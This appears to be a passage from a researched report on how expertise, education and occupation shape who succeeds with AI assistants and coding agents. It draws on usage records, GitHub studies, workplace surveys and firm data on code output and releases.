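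Lokshin asks readers to imagine someone consulting a very knowledgeable colleague for a paper on life on other planets. A person who knows nothing about the field might ask whether there are dinosaurs on Jupiter, hear that there are not, and get no further. A planetary scientist would ask how well a telescope can detect methane on distant planets, and each answer would lead to another question. As evidence, Lokshin cites the Kenyan trial by Otis and colleagues, where revenue rose 15% at strong businesses and fell 8% at weak ones.

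The argument about phrasing fits the results for GPT models and for Claude, though Lokshin measures nothing himself. The argument about knowledge is less certain. A beginner could ask a good AI what scientists in the field are trying to find out, and it would explain. Anand and Idan's roadmap gave beginners similar help, and it seems to have narrowed the gap. The Kenyan owners probably differed in money as well as knowledge.

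Lokshin is right, however, that missing knowledge is harder to replace than missing technique. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) describes a test of this with the 2026 model GPT-5.6 Terra. In 40 mathematical tasks, the model had to convince a checking program that it had found the answer. The researchers wrote prompts to imitate users with different kinds of knowledge.

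| Prompt | Tasks solved, out of 40 |
| --- | --- |
| No extra help | 9 |
| The general idea behind the method | 9 |
| General engineering advice | 14 |
| How the particular problem was built, and a strategy for it | 22 |

A recent model still performed much better with help from someone who knew the particular problem, but no better with help from someone who knew only the general theory, which it had probably learned already. No real users took part, and mathematicians' problems are very different from office work. Still, the pattern matches the invoice job, where the AI mainly lacks facts about one business.

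The advantages most likely to fade are therefore those that come from technique, such as worked examples, step-by-step instructions and advanced vocabulary. The advantage from planning files and shared instructions may also fade if agents learn to write and maintain them. Long-time users in Anthropic's data could also lose whatever part of their lead comes from knowing what a particular model handles badly.

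Some results that seem to show the value of knowing what one wants may also fade. In the picture-copying experiment, people had to describe an image that the AI could not see. Current models accept pictures, so a user could now upload the image. In the Zurich experiment, an agent that can operate other software could now open the sample program, try its features and copy them. When people can show an AI what they want, describing it well matters less, and the advantage that came with writing skill and computer-science knowledge partly disappears.

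Uploading an example does not help when the relevant facts exist only in somebody's head, like the arrangement the office manager made by phone. An agent also cannot decide what she wants when she has not decided herself. A better model could help with both problems by asking good questions, but she would need to know the business well enough to answer them.

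## Usage records of coding agents: who succeeds

Usage records cover work that people choose for themselves. They span months and include far more people than most experiments, in which researchers choose the task and watch people do it for an hour or two. Some records are transcripts of conversations between a person and an AI agent, and others are the traces that finished code leaves in online archives. People in these records were not randomly assigned to use AI, so the records are better evidence of who does well with AI than of who gains from having it.

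### How Anthropic rated 400,000 sessions

*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) analyses about 400,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, an AI agent sold by Anthropic that reads a project's files, edits code and runs commands. About 235,000 people ran the sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, read each transcript and answered set questions about it. To protect privacy, the researchers saw only totals for groups of users.

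The model inferred each user's occupation from clues such as file names, vocabulary and documents like legal filings or clinical data. The researchers told it not to treat programming as a sign of a programming job, so a lawyer who writes a script to flag contracts with missing clauses counts as a lawyer. The model could infer an occupation in about 70% of sessions.

It also rated how well the user seemed to know the task, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The rating considered how precisely the user gave directions, what the user asked Claude to verify, and whether the user corrected Claude more often than the reverse. A senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if she states which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and catches a case the script gets wrong.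 The office manager with the unpaid invoices would presumably rate highly if she told the agent which customers have sixty days to pay.

The researchers measured success in two ways. For "judged success", the model rated whether the person had achieved their goal fully, partly or not at all. "Verified success" also required hard evidence in the transcript, such as passing tests, a matching commit (a saved change to a project's code) or the user's explicit confirmation. They left out the 7.7% of sessions that had no clear goal.

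Finally, the model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and noted whether the user or Claude made them. Planning decisions concern what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished. Execution decisions concern which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. A typical session had about four rounds, and in each round Claude took about ten actions, such as reading a file or running a command, in response to the user's instruction.

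An instruction in an expert-rated session led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with 5 actions and 600 words in a novice-rated one. Much of that difference comes from the kind of work. After adjusting for the type and value of the work, the month, the occupation and the model, the researchers found that each step up the scale was associated with 9% more actions and 13% more output, or about 41% more actions and 63% more output over the four steps from novice to expert.

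### Occupation counts for little, expertise for more

The first two rows of the table cover sessions that produced code. The other rows cover all sessions with a clear goal. The researchers adjusted those figures for the type, subject and value of the work, the month, and whether the user worked in software.

| Sessions | Verified success | At least partial success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software occupations | 34% | 89% |
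| Other occupations | 29% | 88% |
| Rated novice | 15% | 77% |
| Rated intermediate or higher | 28–33% | 91–92% |
| Rated novice, after something went wrong | 4% | 60% |
| Rated expert, after something went wrong | 15% | 80–81% |

The ten largest occupational groups all came within seven points of software workers on verified success. Managers did slightly better than software workers. They may be good at delegating, or they may just be more likely to tell Claude that the result is right, which counts as evidence of success.

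The division of decisions may explain why a coding background can matter so little. Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, which require operating skill, while people still made most of the planning decisions, which require knowledge of the problem. In economic terms, the agent replaces operating skill and complements domain knowledge. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code also fell from 33% to 19% over the seven months, so trained programmers had an advantage less often.

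However, occupation is a poor measure of coding ability. A physicist or a financial analyst may write code every day, and both would count as "other occupations". The figures therefore don't show that people who can't program do nearly as well as people who can. The expertise rating doesn't isolate domain knowledge either, because it measures command of the task, which is often software work. In Anthropic's example of an expert session, the user shows deep knowledge of a codebase. Anthropic concludes that domain expertise makes the tool more effective and coding proficiency doesn't, but testing that would require rating the two separately. In the Zurich study of vibe coding, students who knew more computer science built better programs, even though they didn't see any code.

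### Why most of the gain comes early

On every measure, success rises most between novice and intermediate and little after that. In the invoice job, a manager who knows that some customers have longer to pay can tell the agent so and spot a list that doesn't allow for this. Someone who doesn't know this may accept a wrong list. Deep knowledge of accounting standards would add little, partly because the model already contains most of what the textbooks cover. Anthropic also concludes that a working grasp of a field brings most of the benefit.

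Two features of the measurement may also flatten the curve. First, the model may distinguish novices from everyone else more reliably than it distinguishes intermediates from experts, which would put some people at the wrong level. Second, a success rate doesn't measure the value of each success. Among sessions that ran into trouble, the estimated value of the work, based on a rough comparison with freelance prices, roughly doubled from the bottom of the scale to the top. Experts could therefore produce much more value than intermediates even if both succeeded equally often.

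None of these figures measures a gain, because the records don't include anyone working without Claude Code. Suppose verified success with the tool is 15% for novices and 33% for experts, and that without it novices could have completed 2% of their tasks and experts 25%. Then novices gained 13 points and experts gained 8, so the gap narrowed. If the experts could have completed only 10% without it, they gained 23 points and the gap widened. The phrase "persistent returns to expertise" in Anthropic's title means that people who know more still succeed more often, which is true in both cases.

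### Two ratings from one transcript

The same model rated both the user's expertise and the outcome from the same conversation. If a session goes well, the user may look more competent than they are. Claude is also less likely to correct a user whose plan happens to work, and the expertise rating depends partly on who corrects whom.

The two ratings also overlap more directly, because what users ask Claude to verify counts towards their expertise and passing tests count as evidence of success. Suppose novices and experts both get what they want in 60% of sessions, but experts have Claude run tests in half of theirs and novices in a quarter. If tests were the only evidence, verified success would be 30% for experts and 15% for novices, close to the 33% and 15% that Anthropic found. Some of that gap probably reflects how people work with the agent rather than how often they get what they want.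 Testing habits can't explain all of it, since novices were also less likely to reach partial success, which doesn't require tests.

Researchers could reduce this problem by rating a person's expertise only from their opening request or their other sessions, and by measuring success from what later happened to the code.

Another bias may work in the opposite direction, making novices look more successful than they are. METR (2026) had a GPT-5 judge read 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its own technical staff to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. The judge tended to assume success when a user left without complaining. It also read each session separately, so it missed cases where someone later undid the work or started again from scratch. An expert who notices a mistake complains in the transcript, while a novice who doesn't notice it leaves satisfied. The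 people in Ma and colleagues' experiment who missed the flaw in their models would probably have left transcripts that look successful.

The overlap between the ratings probably exaggerates the advantage of expertise, and unnoticed mistakes probably hide some of that advantage. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

Anthropic checked its ratings against records that software keeps automatically. More than 90% of the sessions that the model labelled as creating or changing code contained code changes. The ratings also matched those of a stronger reference model in most sessions. The first check is weak evidence that the model can judge expertise, and both models may overrate confident users. Anthropic acknowledges that many sessions are too long and complex for human labels to be a reliable standard.

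Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns outside researchers more generally that Claude will produce a judgment on every conversation if the question demands one, even when there is little evidence. Asked how a user feels about running, for example, it might infer dislike from a request for book recommendations. Anthropic's expertise study avoided this problem for occupation by letting the model leave a session unclassified.

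### Who is in the data and who collects it

Users chose Claude Code themselves, and accountants and lawyers who choose a programming agent are unlikely to be typical of their professions. Anthropic is therefore comparing software workers with some of the most technically confident people in other fields. The five-point gap would probably be wider if every accountant in a large firm had the tool. People also chose their tasks, so the figures measure how often they succeeded at what they thought worth trying. The study left out sessions in third-party code editors and automated runs in which nobody converses with the agent.

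Anthropic also has an interest in the results, since a finding that people in any occupation can succeed with Claude Code helps to sell it, though it published the less flattering finding about novices too. Three outside research groups have since designed their own studies of Claude usage, under contracts that let them publish results unfavourable to the company (Anthropic, 2026). One group, at Stanford University, found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of ordinary chat conversations, which resembles the division of planning decisions in Claude Code.

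METR, another of the three groups, is studying about 250,000 Claude Code conversations from April and May 2026. Its analysis is unfinished, and the early results concern how much time newer models save, not who succeeds. All three groups, like Anthropic's own researchers, received only summary data. Nobody can read the conversations behind a category, so errors from a badly worded question are hard to catch, as Anthropic admits.

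### What happens to the code afterwards

Anthropic cannot tell from a transcript whether anyone used the code after the session ended. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) goes one step further, with almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. The logging tool links each session to the resulting commit and records whether a person or an agent wrote each line.

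A model rated 87.5% of these sessions at least 50 out of 100 for success. People who read a sample of 100 sessions rated 88 of them at least 50. But only 59% of the code that agents produced ended up in a commit, and developers deleted most of the rest. The ratings can still be right, because a developer can get what they want after throwing away two drafts. A successful conversation can therefore involve a lot of unused work, and the limits of transcripts apply to human readers as well as to the model.

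Keeping more of an agent's code isn't always a good sign. In vibe-coding sessions, where agents wrote more than 99% of the committed code, developers kept 65% of what the agent had written, compared with 56% when developers and agents both wrote code. An automatic scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines in the vibe-coded commits and 0.15 in the jointly written ones. Baumann and colleagues point out that people may keep more code because it is better or because they examine it less. A novice who can't read code would tend to keep all of it.

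The logs also miss some abandoned sessions. The average success rating was 73 out of 100, but the true average would be 59 if another 20% of sessions ended in failure without leaving a log. Anthropic's data do include abandoned sessions. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of those rated novice ended in failure with no code written, compared with 5% to 7% in the other groups. This is some of the study's better evidence about novices, because the amount of code written doesn't depend on a model's rating.

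Transcripts also leave out the extra work that agents can create for colleagues. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of engineers' use of agents, 55% of the 299 people who answered said they had handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated. They lost an average of 1.6 hours a week to it. Among team leads, 73% reported handling such material, compared with 50% of others. If a beginner's session succeeds because a senior colleague later repairs the code, someone reading only the transcript would credit the beginner.

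### Output on GitHub

Finished code avoids some of these problems, and it can show how a person's output changes over years. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti et al., *Science*, January 2026) estimates how much of the Python code on GitHub, the largest website for sharing code, came from AI, and examines whether developers produced more as they used AI more.

The researchers first had to recognise AI-written code, which usually carries no label. They took functions (self-contained blocks of code) that people had written in 2018, before capable AI existed. One language model described each function in English, and a second wrote new code from that description. The researchers then trained a classifier on the pairs of human and AI functions. Given one function of each kind, it would rank them correctly about 96% of the time. The researchers applied it to five million functions by about 160,000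 developers in six countries, covering 2019 to 2024.

By the end of 2024, AI wrote about 29% of new Python functions in the United States. Newcomers to GitHub used it for 37% of their code and the most experienced developers for 27%. In a comparison of each American developer's output across quarters, with trends common to everyone removed, a rise in AI use from zero to 29% was associated with 3.6% more commits. The increase was 6.2% for senior developers and not statistically significant for early-career developers, even though they used AI more. Senior developers also started using more new combinations of code libraries, which suggests that they moved into unfamiliar kinds of programming.

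The GitHub result seems to contradict the Copilot trials that Cui and colleagues analysed, in which newer employees seemed to gain more, although that difference could be chance. The GitHub comparison also doesn't establish that AI caused the extra commits, since starting a big new project may lead a developer both to use more AI and to commit more code. Commits are a crude measure too, because a beginner with AI might save fewer but larger changes.

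Errors in the classifier could also hide a gain for beginners. When researchers measure AI use imprecisely, they tend to underestimate its effect, and Daniotti and colleagues think this makes their own estimates too low. If early-career developers publish less code, the classifier has fewer functions to work from, so it would measure their AI use less accurately and the estimated effect would shrink more. Even without these errors, a finding of no significant effect would not rule out a small one.

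The GitHub study is larger than the experiments and covers a longer period. In an experiment, people get a tool for a few weeks or months, while these records show people taking it up at their own pace, on projects they care about. But the records only cover people who already program in public, and they end in 2024, before agents were common.

### Agents on a programming platform

Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, studied the arrival of agents on Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. Schulz summarises the results in *The productivity impact of coding agents*, published by Cursor. After Cursor made its agent the default way to generate code, organisations already using the editor merged 39% more pull requests relative to the trend in organisations that weren't. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise significantly.

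According to *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, a newsletter article from Research-Driven Engineering Leadership, the 39% comes from a comparison of 24 organisations that had access with only 8 that didn't. Companies that adopt a new editor early may also be growing faster, and with 8 comparison companies one unusual firm can shift the result. The 39% is an average for whole organisations, so it doesn't show whose output rose. It includes the time colleagues spent reviewing each other's code, which experiments on individuals miss.

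Sarkar used years of work experience to measure skill among 86,665 developers. Those with 6.6 more years of experience (one standard deviation) accepted the agent's code at a 6% higher rate. If the average developer accepted 50% of the agent's edits, for example, these developers would accept 53%. More experienced developers were also 1.6 percentage points more likely to plan a change with the agent before asking for code. With Cursor's older autocomplete feature, which works like the early Copilot, less experienced developers accepted more.

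Schulz suggests that experienced developers may instruct agents better, judge the results with more confidence or give agents clearer tasks. These are plausible, but acceptance doesn't show that the code was good. Designers on the platform accepted agents' code 14% more often than engineers did, though they are unlikely to be better at directing a coding agent. They may bring easier tasks or accept code because they can't tell what is wrong with it. The same doubt applies to the junior developers who accepted more autocomplete suggestions.

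### How far the records agree

The three studies define both skill and success differently.

| Study | More skilled means | What counts as doing well | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Better apparent grasp of the task | Session succeeds | Rises mostly up to intermediate |
| Daniotti and colleagues | Senior, not early-career | More commits as AI use rises | Only seniors clearly gain |
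| Sarkar | More years of work | Accepting the agent's code | Rises slightly |

In all three studies, more skilled people do better, which makes it less likely that a flaw in one method produced the pattern. But only the GitHub study estimates a gain from using AI, and it ends before agents became common. The evidence that the most skilled gain most from agents is therefore weaker than the agreement among the three studies suggests.

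Sarkar's contrast between autocomplete and agents fits Ide and Talamàs's model, in which assistants favour the least knowledgeable and agents the most knowledgeable. The Copilot trials fit too, since Copilot was then only an assistant. The GitHub study doesn't fit, because the senior developers gained even though most of the AI-written code in it must have come from chatbots and autocomplete. Until a study randomly assigns both kinds of tool to beginners and experts, the shift from assistants to agents remains only one possible explanation for the different results.

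In Anthropic's records, software workers and everyone else both succeeded more often between October 2025 and April 2026, and the gap between them stayed at about five points. The company suggests that a drop in the value of expertise as models improve would mean that models had begun to supply the judgment that users now bring. But the mix of users also changed, and management, sales and legal work grew fastest outside software. If later users were less technical than earlier ones, the constant gap could hide progress among people who don't program for a living.

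## Surveys and account data: who uses these tools, and for what work

A tool that would help the least skilled most does little for them if they don't use it. In Anthropic's records, people who don't work in software succeeded with a coding agent nearly as often as software workers did, but the records cover only people who chose to use one. Surveys also reach people who have never tried AI, but they are less precise because people answer from memory and most questions are about AI in general, not about using it to operate software.

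### How many people use AI at work

Recent estimates of the share of US workers who use AI at work range from 38% to 55%, mostly because survey organisations ask different questions. Gallup asks employees how often they use AI in their role (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), with answers from daily to never (The Common Sense, *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work*, 2026). The survey described in the Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) asked about 11 job tasks and gave voice recognition and machine learning as examples of AI. The Pew Research Center asked people whether they ever use a chatbot "like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot", and then whether they use one for tasks at work (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). The Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly online survey of working-age Americans, has its own question,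 quoted in FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026). Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) gives that survey's result for November 2025.

| Survey | What it asked workers | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Census Bureau, March 2026 | Have you used AI on the job for any of 11 tasks? | 55% had |
| Gallup, August 2026 | How often do you use AI in your role? | 53% at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week, 16% daily |
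| Real-Time Population Survey, November 2025 | "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" | About 41% yes |
| Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | Do you ever use chatbots for tasks at work? | 38% yes |

These figures are more consistent than they seem. Among people the Census Bureau counted as using AI at work, 30% had not used it in the previous week and 24% had used it every day. That works out to about 39% of all workers using it that week and 13% using it daily. Gallup also found 13% daily use in the first quarter of 2026.

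Most of this use has little to do with operating software. Kemp (2026) reports in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* that, of employees who used AI in the second quarter, 51% used it for writing and editing and 49% for search or research, but only 16% for help with coding and 18% for data analysis. Since 52% of employees used AI at all, those last two groups are about 8% and 9% of the workforce. A few more may have asked a chatbot for a spreadsheet formula and counted that as general problem-solving.

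### Education, income and age

In the Census Bureau's survey, 46% of workers with at least a bachelor's degree had used AI at work to interpret, translate or summarise information. The share was 25% among workers with some college and 16% among those with a high-school diploma or less. The gap was much smaller in recent use among people who used AI at work at all. In the previous week, 75% of those with at least a bachelor's degree, 62% of those with some college and 59% of those with a high-school diploma or less had used it on at least one day.

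With a gap in use this large, a tool that helps less educated users more can still widen the difference between the groups. Suppose American workers who use AI to interpret or summarise information, 16% of the less educated and 46% of graduates, had the same gains as participants in the Argentine experiment by Cruces and colleagues (1.24 standard deviations for the less educated and 0.83 for the more educated), and other workers gained nothing. The average gain would then be about 0.20 standard deviations across all less educated workers and 0.38 across all graduates, so the difference between the groups would grow. To prevent that, the share of less educated workers who use AI would have to be at least two thirds of the graduates' share, and it is about one third. This is only an illustration, because the two studies cover different countries and define education differently.

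Part of the gap comes from the jobs themselves. A roofer has fewer reports to summarise than an accountant, and would gain little from a tool for summarising them even if it were free and easy to use.

Richer people also use AI more. Gottfried and colleagues found that 41% of adults with lower incomes ever use a chatbot, compared with 49% of those with middle incomes and 66% of those with upper incomes. *Who Benefits From AI?* (Bailey, 2026) cites a wider gap in Census Bureau data, from 42% in households earning under $25,000 to 77% in those earning $150,000 or more. But according to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026), these data are from June 2025 and count people who said that anyone in their household had used AI in the past two months. Larger households tend to have both more earners and more members who might have used AI, which may widen the gap. *Who Uses Artificial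 Intelligence and Who Resists?*, a regression analysis of answers from 7,209 adults in the same survey, found that use rose strongly with both education and income and fell with age.

Bailey also cites a *Financial Times* and Focaldata poll of American and British workers, in which more than 60% of high earners used AI daily, compared with 16% of lower earners. The poll probably reached unusually keen users, since Gallup puts daily use among all American employees at 16%, but the direction of the gap is the same.

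In the population as a whole, chatbot use falls with age. In the Pew survey, 66% of adults under 30 used chatbots, compared with 61% of those aged 30 to 49, 42% of those aged 50 to 64 and 23% of those aged 65 or over. The gap is much narrower among people with jobs. The Census Bureau found that 34% of workers under 50 had used AI for writing at work, compared with 29% of older workers, and found no reliable difference in using AI to search for information.

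Gottfried and colleagues also asked the 51% of adults who don't use chatbots why not. Lack of interest was a major reason for 60% of them, privacy for 54% and distrust of the answers for 45%. Not knowing how to use a chatbot was a major reason for 29%, or about 15% of all adults, which is a lot for a tool that accepts ordinary sentences. But an even easier interface would not address the main reasons most non-users give.

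### Rank and occupation

Leaders and managers use AI more often than other employees. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* (2026) reports that 51% of leaders used AI at least a few times a week in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 36% of managers and 26% of employees who manage nobody. In 2023 the figures were 17%, 15% and 9%. Leaders are still about twice as likely as non-managers to use AI that often, but the gap has grown from 8 percentage points to 25. Using Gallup's data on more than 30,000 employees, Makridis found in *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (2026) that growth in frequent use after 2024 came from occasional users who began to use AI more often, rather than from people who had never used it.

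Daily use also varies by industry, from 44% in technology and 29% in finance to between 8% and 17% in most others. Industries and ranks are broad categories, but Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, used the Real-Time Population Survey to measure use in particular jobs. They showed each worker the ten most important tasks in their occupation, taken from O*NET, a US government database of occupations. Workers marked the tasks they did, then the ones they used AI for. The four survey rounds, from August 2025 to May 2026, covered about 14,000 workers.

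Managers and professionals used AI most, especially in business, finance and computing. Clerical workers used it less than predicted by published scores of how far AI could affect each occupation. Bick and colleagues suggest that these workers may have modest technology skills and face rules on compliance and data privacy. Their lower use matters for natural-language interfaces because clerical workers handle many of the lists and records that an AI agent could process for them. Occupations where AI use exceeded the predictions tended to give workers more freedom over how they do their jobs.

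Bick and colleagues call the use of AI "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers use it, but only one out of six occupations has more than 70% using it. Workers who do nearly the same job therefore often differ in whether they use AI, which occupational averages don't show.

One explanation is that learning to use AI takes some initial effort, which people make when they have a task where the benefit is obvious. They can then apply what they learned to other tasks. Consistent with this, workers who did a task for which AI use was common were also more likely to use AI for their other tasks. Enthusiasm for technology could produce the same pattern, but it less easily explains another finding by Bick and colleagues, that outside influences on AI use at work predicted use at home. If they are right, the gap in use may shrink as more people find a first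 use, though people whose jobs offer an obvious one will have had a head start.

### Who has moved on to agents

Codex is an AI agent for programming and other office work that OpenAI released in April 2025. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares the use of Codex and ChatGPT among people with personal accounts, people with accounts through an organisation, and OpenAI's own staff. The table covers the 28 days to 11 June 2026. Its last column shows Codex's share of the text that the two products generated.

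| Users of ChatGPT or Codex | Used Codex at least once | Codex's share of the text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Individuals | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organisations | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's staff | Almost all | 99.8% |

The few individuals who used Codex generated, on average, at least about 20 times as much text with it as the average individual generated with ChatGPT. But agents like Codex write a lot of code and notes that nobody reads, so the amount of text is a poor measure of useful work.

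The first column understates how many people have an AI carry out work for them, because ChatGPT can also run code and use other tools. If the office manager uploaded her two customer lists to ChatGPT and got back a list of unpaid invoices, she would not count as a Codex user. In one week in June, 21.9% of ChatGPT exchanges used an outside tool, compared with 60.3% of Codex exchanges.

The number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026, and the number of non-developers has grown faster than the number of developers. But Johnston and colleagues classified users by their most common type of request. An accountant who mostly has Codex write scripts counts as a developer, whereas Anthropic's researchers would have counted the same person as an accountant. The faster growth shows that people increasingly use Codex for documents, spreadsheets and other work besides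 programming, but not how many people without programming skills have begun to build software.

For some organisations, Johnston and colleagues could also compare job titles. The average engineer generated 26.8% of their text with Codex, the average data analyst 15.2% and the average member of a legal team 1.9%. Yet Codex generated 17.6% of the text for all legal staff combined. A few of them had evidently moved much of their work to the agent, while most had not touched it.

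Legal and recruiting staff at OpenAI hardly used Codex in January 2026. By early April, it produced about 20% of their text, and within another month about 75%. People with no background in software can therefore take up an agent quickly. But OpenAI's staff know the latest models well, can use them without limits, and work for a company that wants them to use its own product. The company also ran training sessions and collected feedback during those months. Few law firms offer anything similar, and these figures don't measure whether the lawyers' work improved.

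Differences in use within OpenAI also grew while everyone was taking up the same tool. Between November 2025 and June 2026, the amount of AI-generated text rose 13-fold for the median legal employee and more than 50-fold for the median researcher, so the ratio between the two grew by a factor of about 3.8 or more.

### Requests outside people's own occupations

If people use AI to do things they could not do before, some of their requests should concern work that belongs to other jobs. Chin and Richmond (2026), in *Work at the Frontier*, looked for such requests in more than 800,000 work-related messages that Americans sent to ChatGPT. The senders had given their job when they signed up for a business account, but the messages came from their individual accounts. They worked in eight fields: customer experience, design, engineering, finance, human resources, law, marketing and sales.

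A model matched each message to the closest work activity in O*NET, and the researchers compared that activity with the sender's occupation. They classed 61.5% of messages as generic, such as writing emails or scheduling meetings. Another 21.8% concerned the sender's own occupation, and 16.8% concerned a different one. Of the messages that were not generic, 43.5% concerned a different occupation.

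| Sender's field | Share concerning another occupation, generic messages excluded |
| --- | --- |
| Customer experience | 77% |
| Design | 75% |
| Law | 56% |

Generic messages make up much of the total, so percentages of non-generic messages are higher than the same counts would be as percentages of all messages. Among designers, 35.2% of all messages concerned another occupation's work. Tasks from outside a user's own occupation came most often from engineering and marketing. In customer experience and finance, for instance, about 20% to 22% of non-generic messages concerned engineering tasks, including fixing problems with computer applications.

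Message counts measure requests, not finished work. A customer-service worker who asked eight times about a failing formula and then gave up would add eight messages to the count, while a colleague who got a working formula at the first attempt would add one. Chin and Richmond say they could not see whether anyone used the output, how good it was, whether a specialist checked it, or whether the person could have done the task without AI. Only the last would show a new-task gain, and many workers made their own spreadsheets and fixed their own computers long before ChatGPT. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026), a summary for the public, goes further than the report and describes a substantial part of this use as people expanding their roles.

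The matching can also go wrong. Bick and colleagues examined earlier studies in which models classified chat records without knowing the person's job. These models assigned more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations to editing written materials, a task that O*NET lists for occupations employing only 2.4% of workers. Most people edit as part of another task, such as preparing a legal document. Chin and Richmond knew the senders' jobs and counted editing as generic, which removes the worst of this problem. But a customer-service worker who calculates a refund could still be classified as doing finance work.

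Among people who sent a typical number of messages, those in business accounts with two to five users sent 18.9% of their messages about another occupation's work, compared with 16.3% in accounts with more than 100 users. This suggests that some people really are using ChatGPT for work outside their own occupation, since those in small workplaces are less likely to have an analyst or web developer to ask. However, the difference is small, and the heaviest users showed no such pattern.

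In a survey by the research group Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos, 15% of employed AI users said they had taken on new responsibilities that AI made possible, and 20% said AI now did tasks they used to do themselves (Ipsos, *Half of Americans report using AI services*, 2026). The survey did not test how well they handled the new responsibilities.

### Price, permission and people whom surveys miss

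Most people who use AI for work do so at least partly through their own accounts. Ipsos (2026) asked 373 of them whether their employer paid for or provided the service. Half used only a personal subscription or free access, 33% used a service from their employer, and 11% used both. Price is therefore not much of a barrier to basic use. Price is also probably not the main reason so few individuals use Codex, since OpenAI had opened Codex to people on free plans by the time of the study.

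A personal account usually has no connection to the employer's systems, though. The office manager could ask a free chatbot for a formula, but an agent can match the invoices only if it has the files. If the wholesaler forbids staff to upload customer data, she has to copy formulas into cells herself. A worker's access to an agent, rather than just an assistant, can therefore depend on the employer's rules.

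Gallup found that 49% of employees said their organisation had integrated AI, but only 26% said it had communicated a clear plan for doing so. In organisations that had adopted AI, 78% of employees who strongly agreed that their manager supported its use were frequent users, compared with 44% of other employees. Managers may encourage AI mostly where it already suits the work, so their support may not cause all of that difference.

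Surveys provide less evidence about language. Ipsos interviewed people only in English. Pew offered its survey in English and Spanish, and found that 49% of Hispanic adults used chatbots, the same as the national average. Use was highest among Asian adults, at 70%, but that figure covers only those who speak English.

Workplace surveys also leave out everyone without a job. In the Pew survey, 22% of adults were retired, 12% were not working for pay, and 6% were unable to work because of a disability. Some of them could gain a lot from directing a computer in plain language, particularly people who find a mouse or a crowded menu hard to use. Among working-age adults, generative AI use outside work rose from 45.9% in the second quarter of 2025 to 54.8% a year later, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work* (2026), but that series excludes people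 over 64.

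## Data on jobs, pay and inequality

Surveys and usage records show who uses AI and for what, but little about whether those people earn more. Payroll records, tax registers and job advertisements cover pay and employment but seldom show how well people use computers.

Suppose the wholesaler used to pay a freelance programmer $400 a month for lists of unpaid invoices, and the office manager now makes them with an AI agent in an hour. She produces more than before, but may see none of the $400 in her pay. If any colleague could type the same request, the wholesaler has no reason to pay her extra for it. If rival wholesalers save as much, competition may push down prices, so customers get the money. Otherwise the owner keeps it. If somebody has to check every list against the accounts before the salespeople can use it, that uses up part of the saving. For any of these reasons, workers can get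 almost none of the gain in their pay, even when the gain on the task is large.

### More code, few more releases

Pass-through is easiest to measure in software development because programmers leave a dated record of each stage of their work. The last stage is a release, a version they publish for users.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub between 2022 and 2026. They compared each developer who began using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until they finish.

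| Stage of work | Output with all three tools, as a multiple of output without them |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the need for people to review, combine and launch the work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, so more of one can hardly make up for a shortage of the other. In a simplified one-stage model with this elasticity, where code and review count equally and reviewers work no more than before, doubling the amount of code raises output by 21%. An unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26%.

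They also found that the number of new apps has risen sharply since mid-2025 in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, and mildly in the Google Play Store. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in these marketplaces or in a fourth, SourceForge. A growing share of new apps had almost no users. The additional apps may be poor, or people may not have discovered them yet.

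Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a similar pattern inside companies. Using data on 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026, they compared firms that adopted AI coding tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all. Agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. However, the firms completed few, if any, additional tasks in their project-tracking systems, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. Code review had become the bottleneck. Reviews took longer and contained more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision.

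The rise in lines of code is far smaller in Chen and Stratton's data than on GitHub, partly because they average over everyone in a firm, including engineers who barely use the tools. They found no effect of agents on total employment and could rule out a fall of more than 2.9%. For engineers alone, they could rule out only a fall of more than 13.8%, so programmers may still have lost a fair number of jobs.

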